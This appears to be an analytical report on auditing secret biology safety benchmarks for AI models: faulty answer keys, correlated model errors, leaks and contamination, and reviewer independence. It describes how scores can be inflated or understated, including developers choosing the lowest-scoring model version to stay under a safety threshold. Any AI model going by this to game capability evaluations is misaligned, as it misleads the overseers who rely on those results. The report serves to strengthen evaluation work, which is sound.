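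In the next stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, keeping each question's original purpose. Models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose one version or combined several, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, and each is labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

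The 27% figure probably understates how many of the original questions were sound, because Zhai and colleagues deliberately preferred losing a good question to keeping a bad one. Some of the 1,143 revised questions also had correct answer keys, since a revision could fix a formula, add a missing condition or improve the worked solution. In computer science, for example, notation and formatting errors made up about 95% of the faults in the wording of revised questions.

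Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. On questions where the experts had changed the wording or the answer, the average gain was 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 33% to 43% on the whole test and from 14% to 52% on the changed questions. (These comparisons left out questions with images.)

We would expect gains of this size if many of the old keys were wrong. They don't establish that the new keys are right, because scores would also rise if the editors had adopted mistakes that the models share. The prompt that asked a model to suggest a repair included earlier models' answers to the question. Another prompt told a model that it was "the final adjudicator" between candidate repairs, although according to the main text, experts have that job. Zhai and colleagues say they treated the models' answers as diagnostic signals and did not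 accept agreement as proof. A check of the new keys by specialists who hadn't seen any model's answers would still be better evidence than the scores.

The researchers work at Alibaba, many of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, so they had an interest in how the corrected test ranked models. The published results show no sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the whole test, slightly less than the average gain for the seven models in the results table.

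### Confidence and faulty questions

Zhai and colleagues also report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the test. When they repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, but it barely changed across the whole test. Low confidence may therefore help to find ambiguous questions.

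A confident answer that contradicts the key can be a sign that the key is wrong. The model's confidence alone can't show this, because the model never sees the key, so correcting the key leaves its confidence unchanged. On the changed questions, the mismatch between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on the test's calibration scale, which suggests that many confident answers were marked wrong under the old keys. But like the score gains, this improvement would also appear if the editors had moved the keys towards the models' mistakes.

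### The biology questions

Zhai and colleagues break down results by subject only for the 1,832 questions they did not accept unchanged. Of those in biology and medicine, more than 92% had valid wording, but 38.2% had wrong answers, and about two-thirds of the worked solutions were invalid. In revised biology questions, 97.2% of the answer faults were plain errors rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers. This was the highest proportion among the five subjects.

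One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The answer key originally listed the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The revised key lists the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Flagging is well suited to this kind of mistake because the question is clear and the right answer is in textbooks.

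The 38.2% figure leaves out the biology questions that passed, so it doesn't apply to all biology questions. If biology questions passed as often as the rest of the test, the overall rate of wrong answers would be about 28%, close to the 29% that FutureHouse found for biology and chemistry. That assumption may be wrong, so the match could be a coincidence.

Reviewers left only about 3% of biology answers uncertain, compared with roughly two-thirds or more in physics and engineering. They would probably be less sure about questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, because the answers may be missing from both the models and the literature.

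### How often a flag is right

The best evidence for flagging questions on a secret test comes from FrontierMath. In an earlier description of the test, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. The later AI-assisted audit corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Either the second reviewers missed many errors or the audit applied a stricter standard. Scores then rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

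Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tried to measure the accuracy of flags directly. They collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 items from seven public tests. Their method resembles the item-total correlation that exam boards use, with models in place of people. For each item, the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is

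c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* controls how sharply the probability changes with ability, and *c* and *d* are the probabilities approached by very weak and very strong models. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1, because a strong enough model nearly always matches the key. If the key is wrong, better models tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted the answers better.

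Land and Bikel's labels mark 81% of flagged items as wrong or too subjective to have a single answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. GPT-5.4 produced those labels by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the 81% partly measures how well one set of models agrees with another. Land and Bikel also counted every GPQA item as correct because judging those items requires domain expertise. Their result therefore provides little evidence of how well flagging works on questions written by specialists, which are the ones that matter here.

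An owner who can't run 114 models can probably get most of the benefit from a few strong ones. Land and Bikel compared ways of choosing the 200 most suspicious items. When they used the full method, 95% of the chosen items had wrong labels. When they simply counted how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, 91.5% did, and when they counted all the models equally, 73.5% did.

### When the models make the same mistake

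Water in an open beaker absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes slightly acidic, with a pH of about 5.6. Many people would answer 7, the textbook value for pure water. If the models all answer 7 too, nobody flags the answer key when the author has wrongly recorded 7, but the owner flags it when the author has correctly recorded 5.6.

Models often share mistakes like this because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The rate of choosing the same wrong option was 64% to 74% for Degtiarev and colleagues' three models, and *Do Large Language Models Know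 Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for questions about law.

A rough calculation shows how correlated errors affect the worked example. Suppose two models each answer 20% of the 270 correctly keyed four-option items wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of those items and would agree on a wrong option on 1.3%, falsely flagging about four items. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families. With that correlation, both models would be wrong on about 11.5% of the items. If they then chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, they would falsely flag about 19 items. Assuming they also flag 21 real errors in either case, the share of flags that are real errors falls from 85% to 53%.

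Asking one model repeatedly gives even less independent evidence. The same project found a correlation of 0.68 between errors in repeated attempts by one model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model each medical exam question eight times. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Repetition can still reveal guesses, because they tend to vary.

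Wang and colleagues also challenged the unanimous answers with documents that argued against them. The model abandoned 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. An owner could use a similar challenge to rank flagged items, though the model kept most of its wrong answers.

The owner should not simply replace the key with the majority answer either. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so experts should also see the minority answers after giving their own. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar problem when three models classified students' mistakes in tutoring conversations. The models agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human experts' consensus labels (0.52 to 0.60).

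For multi-select tests, it is better to flag items by comparing the models' complete selections with the answer key, then use the individual statements to show experts where the dispute lies. If two models disagree with the key about a single true-or-false statement, they must agree with each other, so their agreement adds no evidence. Three models that guess will all contradict a correct key one time in eight. Degtiarev and colleagues had the same problem with a set of yes-or-no questions, where models could easily all agree by chance. On an item with five statements, three guessing models would make the same wrong complete selection only about once in a thousand times.

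### When the tested model helps to edit the key

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the editors wrongly change the answer key to match the model's answers on five of the other 40, its score rises to 65 although the model hasn't changed. If they change the key to match all its answers, it scores 100.

Using one model's answers as the key would also inflate some other models' scores. When Kim and colleagues tried this, it usually overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the first model, because they shared some of its mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the first model was wrong.

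The test's owner can reduce this bias by using other developers' models to flag items, and by finalizing the corrected answer key before looking at the tested model's answers. Some bias will remain because models from different companies make some of the same errors. Developers therefore shouldn't have final say over corrections to a test of their own models, even if human experts on their staff make the decisions.

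### Refused questions

Models may refuse to answer the items that most need checking. The gap between OpenAI's two VCT scores for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model refused about 24 items, presumably some of the more sensitive ones. A refusal can't contradict the answer key, so an owner who reviews only flagged items may assume that the refused items are fine.

Degtiarev and colleagues exclude unreadable answers from the vote, so two models decided 17 of their 134 flags. They learned to be careful with missing answers after an earlier version of their software filled them in from the answer key. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven. An owner who counted refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for its higher VCT score, would similarly hide possible errors.

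It is safer to list the refused items separately and send them all to experts. A developer may also be able to use an internal version of a model from before safety training, as OpenAI did to grade its long-form answers, but outside checkers would normally need the developer's help to do this.

### Keeping the items secret

Running 322 items through four models eight times each takes 10,304 requests. If the models run on commercial services, each request sends the text of a withheld item to another company's servers, which may keep a copy. This can also lead to contamination, which the next section covers.

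Open-weight models avoid the problem because the owner can download them and run them on a computer with no internet connection. The main findings of *LLMs as a Jury* also held for a panel of three such models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. These are too big for an ordinary laptop, so the owner would need a secure server. Using only open-weight models also loses some quality. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested different combinations of models as judges, a mixture of frontier and open-weight models gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

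For VCT, it may be possible to get that mixture without sending the items anywhere new. Developers already share the test, so each could run its own model on its own servers and return only item numbers and the statements the model selected. SecureBio could then compare the answers with the key. The answers would need the same protection as the key, since a strong model's selections are a good guide to the correct statements.

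### Replacing the experts altogether

A further step is to let models approve the questions by themselves, which is especially appealing in biology because specialists are scarce. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) did this for part of WMDP++, an extension of the public WMDP test. That part tests whether making a model forget hazardous biology also damages its knowledge of safe, closely related topics. GPT-5.2 wrote its 100 multiple-choice questions, four in each of 25 categories.

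Three models then judged whether the questions were accurate, harmless and hard enough to require professional knowledge. One of these models, GPT-5.2, had written the questions. A human expert checked a parallel set of cybersecurity questions, but no expert checked the biology questions, because it would have taken too much time from highly specialised experts. Diamant and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity check shows their procedure works. It is some evidence, but an expert in computer security can't tell us whether a model gets its biology right.

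The results give a reason to doubt at least one of the judges' verdicts. Before any unlearning, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered all 100 of the supposedly expert-level biology questions correctly, but it scored only 75% on high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. The new questions don't seem to have required expert knowledge. They may have been easy, or their wording may have given away the answers.

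Llama-3-8B matched the answer key on every question in this set, so flagging questions by disagreement would have found nothing to review. Its perfect score is no reason to think the key is wrong, and an easy test can still show whether a model has lost safe knowledge. But a biologist reading ten of the questions could have checked whether they were really hard, and whether any of the answers the models agreed on were wrong.

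## How can a question that was never published still leak?

A perfect score can also mean that the questions were in a model's training data. Llama-3-8B can't have been trained on the biology questions in WMDP++, because GPT-5.2 wrote them more than a year after Llama-3-8B came out. But VCT and TroubleshootingBench are older than the newest models tested on them, and keeping a question unpublished doesn't guarantee that it stays out of training data.

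Leaks can raise a model's score on an unpublished question in four ways. Someone who handled the question may pass it on, perhaps accidentally by pasting it into the wrong window. The paper or protocol it is based on may already be public. The question's writer may reuse the idea in another test or in training data they are paid to write. A developer may also adjust its models in response to their scores, which can happen even if nobody shares the question.

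### The item escapes

Zhang and colleagues took several precautions in their study of novices. Participants agreed not to share the questions, and each test had a code name to make cheating harder. The researchers who dealt with participants had no access to the unpublished answer keys and saw no results until data collection ended. Most people who answered the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for high scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

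Despite the code names, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench (the biology set that includes ProtocolQA), two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked people not to look at the answers.

The study also used 160 unpublished questions from VCT, HPCT, MBCT and World Class Biology. Participants received each question as a PDF and took notes in a Google Doc. Those with AI access could put the question to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 80% reported getting direct answers to key questions, so many presumably pasted in some of the text. Whether a company keeps such queries or trains on them depends on its terms and the type of account.

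An access log is useful only if it covers every tool. The study's platform automatically logged every query to its models except those to Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report. Participants had to submit those reports themselves. The agent could have sent parts of a withheld question to a search engine without the log recording it. A log also can't record whether someone photographed or remembered a question.

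Owners can also expose questions while they are building a test. Phan and colleagues kept some questions from Humanity's Last Exam private to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. But each submitted question first had to prove too hard for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-4o marked the models' attempts against the recorded answers. The private questions had therefore already been sent to commercial services, at least one of which also received the answers, though the companies may well have discarded them.

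OpenAI calls the SecureBio virology questions it uses "fully held-out". Presumably this means they are kept out of training, since OpenAI has the questions and runs them on its own models. SecureBio also tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Only OpenAI could confirm from its own records that none of this material reached a training set.

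### The source is already public

An unpublished question can still leak if the paper it was based on is on the web. Restricting an AI agent to curated sources doesn't help if those sources include that paper. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web before answering. One agent, Valyu, seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. On 100 questions from the medical exam set MedQA, it never opened a page that contained both the question and its answer. But on PubMedQA, a set built from PubMed abstracts, the leakage rate was 78%.

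OpenAI calls two of its own tests uncontaminated based only on where the questions came from. According to OpenAI, it created the tacit-knowledge set in-house with Gryphon Scientific and never published it, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not available online. Scientists who adapted a published protocol had to significantly alter at least several steps. These are sensible precautions against copying and web searches, but they can't rule out that someone later leaked a question, reused its idea or tuned a model to the scores. OpenAI doesn't describe a contamination test for either set. If a scientist changed four steps of a protocol and then wrote a question about a fifth, the answer might still be in the original publication.

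Phan and colleagues looked for public answers to their questions by testing models with and without web search, using search versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models. If a model answered correctly only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Leading models scored about the same before and after the removals.

This audit was worth doing, but it has two weaknesses. It skips any question that the model answers correctly without search, even if the model memorised the answer from a web page during training. Its results also depend on how well the model searches, so a question that passed in 2025 might fail with a better agent now.

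### A writer uses the same idea twice

Even experienced scientists have only so many good troubleshooting stories. Suppose a chemist once lost a week because a Tris buffer changed pH in the cold room. She writes a test question about it. A year later, an AI developer pays her to write training examples, and she reuses the story with different numbers. The two versions don't share a sentence, and she may not remember writing the first.

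This could happen often, because companies such as Scale AI recruit experts both to write tests and to produce training data. OpenAI says its training data include information that human trainers and researchers provide or generate. A test's owner could ask question writers to declare any other paid work for AI developers and not to reuse their ideas, but would have to trust their answers. Searching the training data for copies of the question would not detect a reused idea.

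### Developers tune models to the score

Suppose a developer drops one training method because its model's VCT score fell and keeps another because the score rose. The model never trained on a VCT question, but the developer used VCT scores to choose how to train it. After enough of these choices, the model may do better on VCT than on equally difficult questions that the developer never used.

Choosing among finished models by their scores has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions of a model have the same ability, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points for reasons unrelated to biology. The highest of the 20 scores will be nearly four points too high on average. A developer that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could choose the version with the lowest score, which would be nearly four points too low on average.

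An owner can limit this kind of leak by keeping results secret until the developer has chosen the version it will release. Secrecy works only if an outsider runs the test, and it deprives the developer of an early warning about dangerous capabilities. The alternative is a complete list of test runs, including those on abandoned versions, but only the developer can supply that list.

### Searching for copies

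A *canary string* is a long random string that the owner puts in every file containing test items. Developers can filter out training documents that contain it, and anyone can later check whether a model can complete the string from its first few characters. Nobody can guess a random 32-character string, so a model that completes it has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. That could be a stolen copy of the test or a web page that quotes the string.

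If a model can't complete the canary string, that is very weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions. The model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or someone may have copied a question without the string. For a withheld test, canary strings are more useful for tracing leaks. The owner can put a different string in each person's copy and use it to trace a file found online to the copy it came from.

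A *text-overlap search* looks for the items themselves. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent searches the web while others write code. To check whether the search agent had found the solutions to the test tasks, the researchers compared each correct solution with everything the agent had retrieved for that task, looking for any shared run of ten words or symbols. They found none in 50 tasks from two test sets.

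The method suits computer code because a correct solution is long. It wouldn't work on the Tris question, whose answer is "8.6". The owner would have to search for the question's wording instead, but a reworded copy might not share ten consecutive words with the original. The search could also raise false alarms, because a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements about the experiment described above are true" is 12 words long and could appear in many unrelated exams.

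Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding an AI judge. They measured the longest stretch of text a web page shared with the question, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro decide whether the page revealed the answer. On one set that people had also checked by hand, the judge caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. The method may therefore miss about one leak in six, so a clean result does not rule out a leak.

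Searching a developer's training data requires the developer's cooperation, but the owner of the questions doesn't have to hand them over. It can convert every ten-word run into a *hash*, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse. The developer hashes its training data the same way and looks for matches. This still finds only exact copies, and the owner has to trust the developer to search all the data and report what it finds.

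### Scores with and without web search

If a model scores much higher with web access, it may be finding the answers online, or it may be doing competent research. Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Its score rose from 15.4% without search to 24.8% with it, a net gain of 14 questions. But they detected a page with the recorded answer for only three questions. At least 11 of the 14 must have another explanation, such as useful reading or undetected leaks.

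Their main finding, that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, seems less well supported than this. The figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no links to sites that often host test questions. But a link to such a site doesn't show that an answer leaked, and on two of the other test sets the agent did worse when such links appeared. Three leaked answers could raise the score by at most two percentage points. The questions with and without links may also have differed in difficulty, and the gap between the two groups is only about 1.2 standard errors.

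Comparing scores with and without search can also miss a leak. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so it had almost no room to improve. The 97% could reflect medical knowledge or answers memorised from those same pages in training, and switching off search doesn't show which.

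An agent that searches the web during a test may also leak an unpublished question by sending its wording to a search engine. The question's owner can avoid this by giving the agent an offline collection of papers. Wang and colleagues recommend such isolated collections, along with full records of what an agent searched for and read. For the commercial agents, they could see only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages.

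### Reworded twins

A *twin item* tests the same knowledge as an existing item with different wording and, ideally, a different answer. The original Tris question starts at pH 8.0 and has the answer 8.6, so a twin could start at pH 7.5 and have an answer of about 8.1. A model that can calculate the temperature effect should get both right, while one that memorised "8.6" will get the twin wrong.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 originals and 70 of their twins correctly. It gets both versions right in 66 pairs, only the original in 14, only the twin in 4, and neither in 16. If the change of wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This split is therefore fairly good evidence that the model was exposed to some of the originals.

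The owner can do all this with ordinary access to the model. It mainly takes the experts' time, since they have to check each twin separately. If a twin has a wrong answer key or happens to be harder, the result would look just like memorisation. Twins also can't detect a leak like the one from the chemist who told her Tris story twice, because a model that learned the idea from her training examples would get both versions right.

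### A reserve set

The owner of a well-used test can check whether scores are too high by comparing them with scores on a *reserve set* of questions that no model has seen. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set, and FutureHouse held back part of LAB-Bench.

Small reserve sets provide less evidence than one might expect. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 exposed items and 70% on 60 reserved ones. The standard error of the ten-point gap, which measures how much such gaps vary by chance, is

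√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/60) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors. Even if nothing had leaked and the two sets were equally hard, a gap this large in one direction or the other would appear about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23 points in favour of the exposed items to three points in favour of the reserved ones.

Equal scores wouldn't prove much either. If the model scored 80% on both sets, leakage could still have inflated its score on the exposed items by 11 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gap, the owner would need about 440 reserved items, more than all of VCT contains.

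The owner should choose the reserve set at random before testing any model. Phan and colleagues built a second private set for Humanity's Last Exam from questions that arrived after the first release. They consider these similar in difficulty and quality to the originals, but late contributors may have written different sorts of questions. The owner can check for this by running both sets on an open-weight model released before the test. If a newer model scores ten points lower on the reserved items and the old model does too, those items are probably just harder.

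A reserve set can't reveal a problem that affects all items equally. If every question came from the same collection of published protocols, a model trained on that collection would do equally well on both sets. An item is also no longer in reserve once the owner sends it to a developer's service. To prevent this, the developer would have to let the owner run the model on a computer that keeps no copies of the questions, and few developers would readily do that for their best models.

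### Statistical tests of whether a model saw a text

A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text, and the probabilities are usually higher for text from its training data than for similar text it wasn't trained on. To check for exposure, the owner can compare the original wording of each item with 19 rewordings. If the model wasn't trained on the item and all 20 versions are equally natural, the original has a one in 20 chance of being the most probable. That should happen for about ten of 200 items, so 25 would be strong evidence of exposure. The assumption of equal naturalness is a weak point, because an expert's fluent question may be more probable than 19 laboured rewordings even if the model wasn't trained on it.

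Another test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the items in their original order than in a shuffled one, as it may if it was trained on the whole file. The owner compares the original order with 99 random ones. If the model was never exposed to the file, the original order should rank first only 1% of the time. The owner has to shuffle the items before sharing the file, because a file sorted by topic is more predictable even to a model that has never seen it. The test can detect a stolen file, but probably not the theft of a few questions.

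Both tests need the model's probabilities for the words in the question. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but commercial services often don't reveal them, so the question's owner would need the developer's help. A negative result is only weak evidence that the question didn't leak, because the model may have seen it only once or in a different form.

Checks by outside experts uncover wrong answer keys, which provide another way to test for leaks. A model that works out the Tris question correctly should answer 8.6. If it answers 7.4, it may have made the same mistake as the author, or it may have seen the author's key. One match doesn't prove a leak. But suppose experts have found ten wrong keys and a model matches six. Even if the model had an independent 20% chance of making each author's mistake, the probability of six or more matches would be less than 1%. Owners therefore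 have good reason to keep a private record of the keys they correct.

| Audit | What it can detect | Whose help the owner needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who received an item | Every service that handled it | Photographs, memory, unlogged tools |
| Canary string | Files that entered the training data | The developer's, to search the data | Copies without the string |
| Text-overlap search | Exact or nearly exact copies | The developer's, to search the data | Rewording and short answers |
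| Scores with and without search | Answers found during the test | None, if the search can be switched off | Anything learned in training |
| Reworded twins | Memorised wording and answers | None | Ideas learned elsewhere |
| Reserve set | Leaks and tuning that affect only exposed items | The developer's, to keep the reserve private | Small effects and shared sources |
| Statistical tests | Text seen in training, especially if repeated | The developer's, unless the model is open-weight | Brief exposure and reworded copies |

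### What a leak does to a score

A test score is useful because the items sample a much larger body of knowledge. Suppose troubleshooting in some field depends on 10,000 practical facts, and a test covers 300 of them. A model that knows 40% of the facts should score about 40%, or 120 out of 300. If it then learns another 100 of the tested facts from leaked items, its score rises to 73%, but its knowledge of the field has grown only from 4,000 facts to 4,100, or 41%.

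The model knows those 100 facts and could tell them to a user, but it would be wrong to assume that it knows 73% of the rest. If it has memorised only that the answer to a question is statements 2, 3 and 5, it may not have learned even the tested facts.

Wang and colleagues measured how an agent's accuracy changed when it found a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, Tongyi Deep Research had the right answer 19% of the time just before it opened a page with the recorded answer, and 79% of the time one step later. (The 19% is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted steps without any answer as wrong.) Pages that contained the question's wording without the answer helped much less, which suggests that owners should guard the key even more carefully than the question.

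However, a correct answer still counts if the model learned the biology from published papers. A model that can explain a failed experiment because it was trained on hundreds of papers about the method can give the same explanation to someone planning to do harm. Developers have to judge what help the model would provide, even when the knowledge was already public, because a novice might never have found the right paper or recognised which paragraph mattered.

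If an agent with web search finds a quiz site with the answer key, its score doesn't show how it would handle a new problem. If it instead finds the relevant detail in an obscure methods section and applies it correctly, it has shown a capability that a safety test should count. Both can produce the same score, so someone has to read the record of what the agent searched for and opened to tell them apart.

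Leaks usually make a model look more capable than it is, so a developer may be tempted to dismiss an alarming score as contamination. Before doing so, the developer should have to show that the model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty, with answer keys that outside experts have checked.

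## Who is qualified and trusted to check these questions?

Anyone who checks an unpublished virology question needs recent hands-on experience with the method it covers. They also have to pass vetting, keep the question secret, be independent of both the question's author and the developer whose models it tests, and have several days for the work. Few biologists meet all of these requirements.

Suppose 400 people have used a particular method in the past five years. If half of them have the time, 60% of those have an employer who permits the work, 70% of those pass vetting, and 80% of those have no ties to the question's author or the developer, 67 people remain. Some fields start with far fewer people. If the "handful" of specialists that SecureBio mentions for World Class Biology means ten, the same proportions leave fewer than two, and one of the ten may well have written the question.

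### What counts as an expert

Liu and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of an expert. They required the people who attempted ABC-Bench to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology, and at least two years of programming in Python. Several participants still made coding errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the test's format held some of them back, because biologists would normally use a dedicated design tool for parts of this work instead of writing a script.

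SecureBio requires people who write and review its laboratory questions to have at least one year of graduate-level laboratory research experience, according to its undated FAQ for them. A doctoral student can meet that requirement. Many contributors presumably have more experience, but the minimum is low for a reviewer who may have to tell a question's author that the answer key is wrong. By contrast, the three PhDs who manually questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

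Neither minimum requires the experience to be recent. A biologist who last photographed a gel on film, for instance, may not recognise an overexposed image from a digital camera.

Long experience also doesn't help much in the wrong specialty. SecureBio often gives its human experts only part of a test. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored all of them except one, who had answered just two questions from their own field. That is too few to rank anyone, but a test's owner may have to match experts to questions about that narrowly.

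SecureBio's contributors sign an agreement that covers privacy and pay, and they may not use language models to draft questions. They can stay anonymous, and reviewers aren't told who wrote a question, though in a field of a dozen people a reviewer may recognise a colleague's work from the topic. Some employers restrict paid outside work. SecureBio suggests that contributors check their contracts for exemptions and offers to discuss other kinds of acknowledgement, but these restrictions probably still exclude some scientists with the right experience.

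The work also takes longer than most assessments allow. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, and its three experts spent about 22 hours talking with them. Two blind answers to each of VCT's 322 items, at half an hour per answer, would take 322 hours. But answer keys don't depend on which model is being released, so the owner can have them checked between releases.

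Money seems less of a problem. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per task, with a five-hour limit, or $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours. At that rate, the 322 hours would cost about $13,000. Senior virologists would reasonably want more, but even at $200 an hour the total would be about $64,000, which is small for a test that several of the world's largest AI developers use.

### How many people do the work

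*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval to enter the set.

| Project | Experts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 15 with PhDs | Wrote 542 prompts, each with three rounds of review |
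| ABC-Bench | 9, 12 and 13 on its three tasks | Attempted the tasks, for 175 hours in total |
| Assessment of GPT-5.5 | 3 with PhDs | Questioned the model for about 22 hours |

None of these groups checked answer keys. BioTIER has none because it records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, so its reviewers judged how risky each request was. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective. Three rounds of review suggest care, but we can't infer from them how many wrong keys the same people would catch in VCT.

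It is also unclear how independent the reviewers were. Marshall and colleagues thank an anonymous group of specialists for help with writing. The only people they name as approving prompts are seven of the paper's authors, who all work at SecureBio and also wrote prompts.

### One organisation in many roles

In *SecureBio AI*, their review of 2025, two of SecureBio's directors report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited the organisation's tests in model cards or risk frameworks (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). That year, SecureBio licensed tests to several developers, collected expert baselines for them, did quality control on evaluations and assessed models before release. It also gave developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data.

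The research papers share several authors. Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, is an author of VCT, ABC-Bench, BioTIER, ABLE (a test of protein-design agents), and the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues. Seven of that study's 19 authors worked at SecureBio. Three of VCT's nine authors worked on both WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam, so the public and secret tests come partly from the same people.

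Governments rely on SecureBio too. It has a biology contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio and is led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Over three years, SecureBio will add VCT and other tests to the Commission's assessments and handle quality assurance and human baselines. If the quality assurance covers VCT, the Commission will be relying on the test's author to check it.

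The AI industry provides some of the funding. The Frontier Model Forum supported VCT through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*, and several AI firms helped cover BioTIER's development costs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. SecureBio is less exposed to this risk than most because it also has government contracts and a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

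SecureBio also discloses its funding, never accepts money that depends on its findings, gives developers no control over its assessments, and withholds the answers to privately held tests from the firms whose models it examines. These sensible rules would help if a developer pressed for a flattering result, but they don't help with a mistake that SecureBio's own staff share. A government assessment that used VCT would now repeat that mistake too.

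None of this suggests that SecureBio does poor work. It probably has so many roles because few other organisations were willing to build up the expertise. But its AI team tripled in size in 2025, and each virologist it hires can no longer check its tests as an outsider.

### RAND and the government institutes

RAND, a large American research organisation, is an obvious candidate for a second opinion. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND report by 23 authors that tested models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, and a 2026 one on scoring the risks of AI tools for biological design. RAND's specialists could check VCT's answer keys independently. They would be less independent in judging which knowledge is dangerous, because RAND helped SecureBio develop BioTIER's classification of risks, along with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and others.

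The UK AI Security Institute's public contribution includes Inspect, the software that SecureBio uses to run its tests on models. CAISI has a contract with SecureBio, which suggests that CAISI gets at least some of its biology expertise from outside. Neither fact shows how many people at these institutes could check a virology answer key, and the institutes may have security reasons for not publishing names.

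Consultancies could also check these questions. The page *SecureBio*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists Deloitte and Signature Science as partners in developing one of Anthropic's virology tests, again with SecureBio.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives added expertise and independence of method as separate reasons to bring in outsiders. An owner who recruits from this small circle can get plenty of expertise but little independence.

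### Why experts make the same mistake

From the 1920s until 1956, biologists agreed that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. If five geneticists had answered that question blind in 1950, they would all have written 48 and approved a wrong answer key.

They had learned the number from the same literature, and some who counted for themselves seem to have seen what they expected. Modern validators may also share training, reading and unwritten laboratory habits. Recruitment can make this worse. SecureBio offers contributors $200, according to its FAQ, for each specialist they recommend who supplies at least five questions good enough to keep. Referrals are an efficient way to find trustworthy people, but many of those people will have trained in the same laboratories as the colleagues who recommended them.

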